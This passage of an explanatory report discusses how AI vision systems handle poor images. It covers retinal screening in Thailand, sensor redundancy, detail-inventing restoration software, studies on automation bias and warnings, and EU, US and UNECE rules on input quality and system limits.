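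In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%), partly because of lighting. A good retinal photograph needs a wide pupil and therefore a dark room, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Nurses were frustrated when the system rejected photographs that they felt able to read themselves.

Under the protocol, nurses were to refer a patient to an eye specialist if the system could not grade the photograph. For some patients that meant a long journey and a lost day's work, although nobody had found any sign of disease. Rejecting poor photographs did protect patients from a diagnosis based on them, and an automatic "no disease" result could have been worse. But the developers had set the standard for image quality without allowing for conditions in the rooms where nurses would take the photographs.

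Google then changed what happened after the system rejected a photograph. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, a specialist would review ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the system automatically triggering a referral. The system could keep the same image-quality standard while fewer patients had to travel because of a rejected photograph.

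A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, also had specialists check every photograph. It covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. The study referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines diabetic eye disease, poor vision and ungradable photographs, so it does not show how many people travelled only because of a poor photograph. Screening ended before Beede and colleagues published their findings, so the study did not test a redesigned system. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a published comment on the study, lists supposed benefits that remain open questions, including more objective decisions about ungradable images.

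### Second sensors and safe fallbacks

A second sensor helps if it fails under different conditions from the first. If two sensors each miss 10% of obstacles and their failures are independent, only 1% of obstacles are missed by both. A second camera adds almost nothing when the same low sun blinds both cameras. Whether sensors fail independently is the main technical issue in the dispute over Tesla's removal of radar.

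For a medicine box, the second source could be the barcode. The last digit of a standard retail barcode is calculated from the others and exposes any single-digit error. A scanner that misreads one digit therefore reports a failure, whereas a vision-language model may report a different drug. But the barcode identifies only the product, so the patient still needs the pharmacy label for the prescribed dose.

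When no source is usable, the system needs a safe fallback. An app that reads medicine labels can stop and refer the user to a pharmacist, and an inspection robot can wait for better light. A moving car has no equally simple option, because if it stops suddenly in fog, another vehicle may hit it from behind. It has to start its fallback while its sensors still work well enough for it to slow down or hand control to the driver.

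### When restoration invents detail

Enhancement software can brighten a dark photograph or sharpen a blurred one before the model receives it. Brightening is fairly safe because it only rescales recorded values, though it also amplifies noise. Restoring lost detail is riskier. If x is the true scene, H the blur and n the noise, the camera records

$$y = Hx + n$$

Heavy blur removes almost all fine detail, so many different scenes could have produced the same blurred image. Restoration software trained on sharp pictures outputs a likely one. On a blurred label, it may turn a smudge into a crisp "8" when the printed digit was "3". The software's bias toward likely images is the visual counterpart of the language prior, and the vision-language model has no information showing that the digit is a guess.

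In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained software to convert one type of brain MRI into another. When they changed the proportion of tumour scans in the training data, the software added tumours to healthy brains or removed them from diseased ones. The software translated images rather than deblurring them, but restoration methods that learn what a typical sharp image looks like can fail in the same way.

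Restoration can also get an unreadable image past a quality gate, because the digits it invents have sharp edges. The gate should therefore assess the original photograph, and the system should tell the user when an answer depends on a restored copy. Tran Thanh argues that for an unreadable receipt, asking the user to retake the picture is usually better than a "synthetic best-guess".

### Do people act on warnings?

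An unflagged error can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

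Expressing doubt can reduce this effect. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

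A confidence figure does not help everyone who sees it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that people relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. A radiologist looking at a scan may have that knowledge, but a blind user with a medicine label usually does not.

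The form of the warning matters for images too. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues showed people sets of possible labels for a picture. The sets, particularly small ones, helped most with images unlike the AI's training data. On easy images, they were no better than showing only the AI's top answer, and sometimes worse.

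People start to ignore warnings that come too often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians who received reminders from medical-record software. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made them 30% less likely to accept one, and repeated reminders lowered acceptance further. Users could likewise start to ignore a gate that is usually wrong when it rejects a photograph. None of these experiments tested a vision-language model's warning about a poor photograph, so the size of the benefit from such a warning is unknown.

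### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts most of its safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. These requirements were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed them. The dates below match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| High-risk system | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
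| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other systems already on the market | Only after a significant design change |

According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A developer who knows that blur halves a scanner's accuracy would therefore have to tell the hospital. The instructions must also specify the input data "when appropriate". *Article 15*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. Developers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this, but the article does not require them.

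The organisation using the system must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A clinic that chooses its own camera and room seems to fall under this rule, although the article does not mention image quality. Article 14, included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, notice unexpected performance and disregard its output.

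These articles set no minimum image quality. They do not require a system to decline a poor image, state its confidence in each answer or show that its confidence falls as images get worse. A company could comply by describing the problem in a manual that people may not read while using the system.

The Act also covers some systems in this field only indirectly. It leaves cars to vehicle law, and the 2026 amendment did much the same for machinery, with equivalent requirements due by August 2028. A general assistant that reads food labels to a blind person does not appear to be high-risk unless its maker sells it for a medical purpose.

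### What US medical device rules require

US rules mention poor image quality more directly. One binding rule in the eCFR, the online text of federal regulations, requires a device's labelling to describe situations in which the device may fail, and gives poor image quality as an example. The labelling must also list compatible imaging hardware and protocols. A 2020 rule on govinfo sets similar requirements for certain software that analyses medical images.

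Each rule applies to one type of device, and labelling does not warn doctors about the particular scan they are viewing. A 2025 rule in the eCFR comes closest to a quality gate. It covers software that measures iron in the liver and requires the labelling to include instructions for "acceptance testing of images prior to processing". The rule does not define acceptable image quality or require the software to reject a scan that fails.

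The FDA, the US medical device regulator, gives broader advice in draft guidance from January 2025. It recommends that companies describe the device's inputs, compatible equipment and methods of taking images, and it warns that AI devices can be sensitive to changes in input data. If users can switch quality indicators on and off or adjust alert thresholds, companies should explain how those settings might affect decisions. The recommended device description does not include a test of whether confidence falls on degraded images. The guidance is not binding, even in final form, and an FDA planning list still shows the final version as pending.

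### What driver-assistance rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers impaired sensing in the most detail. It applies to systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. Manufacturers must declare the system's boundaries, meaning the conditions in which it works, and the guidance lists fog, rain and light among the conditions to consider.

If the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must go into stand-by, notify the driver immediately and withdraw its assistance in a controllable way. If it detects that it is approaching one, it must inform the driver "with appropriate lead time". If the system cannot detect a boundary, the manufacturer must convince the approval authority that this does not make the system unsafe.

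The wording sets different requirements for two problems that may look identical to a driver. The system "shall be capable" of detecting a blocked sensor, which counts as a failure, but it only "shall aim to" detect a boundary such as fog. UNECE uses "shall aim to" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. A manufacturer could therefore have a stronger duty to detect mud on a lens than glare on a clean one.

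The regulation sets no minimum visibility and no figure for the lead time, although it is precise about other warnings. For example, the system must prompt drivers to look back at the road after at most 5 seconds. In the earlier calculation, a car blinded by glare at 100 km/h had less than 2 seconds for the alert. The regulation also allows a system to report a failure with only a visual signal, so a silent message like the one Tesla introduced might meet that requirement.

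The United States does not apply UN Regulation 171, so the regulation did not govern the Tesla crashes there. The United Nations (2025) announced amendments to the original text, and a March 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would change how systems must behave at their boundaries.

ISO 21448 (2022), a voluntary standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a camera. Engineers look for the "triggering conditions" behind these hazards, assess the danger, change the design or restrict where the system operates, and test again. They also have to search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of. Under the standard, a missed fog warning would therefore count as a design weakness even if every component worked as specified. But the manufacturer decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, and the standard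 sets no visibility limit, warning time or required accuracy for a confidence signal.
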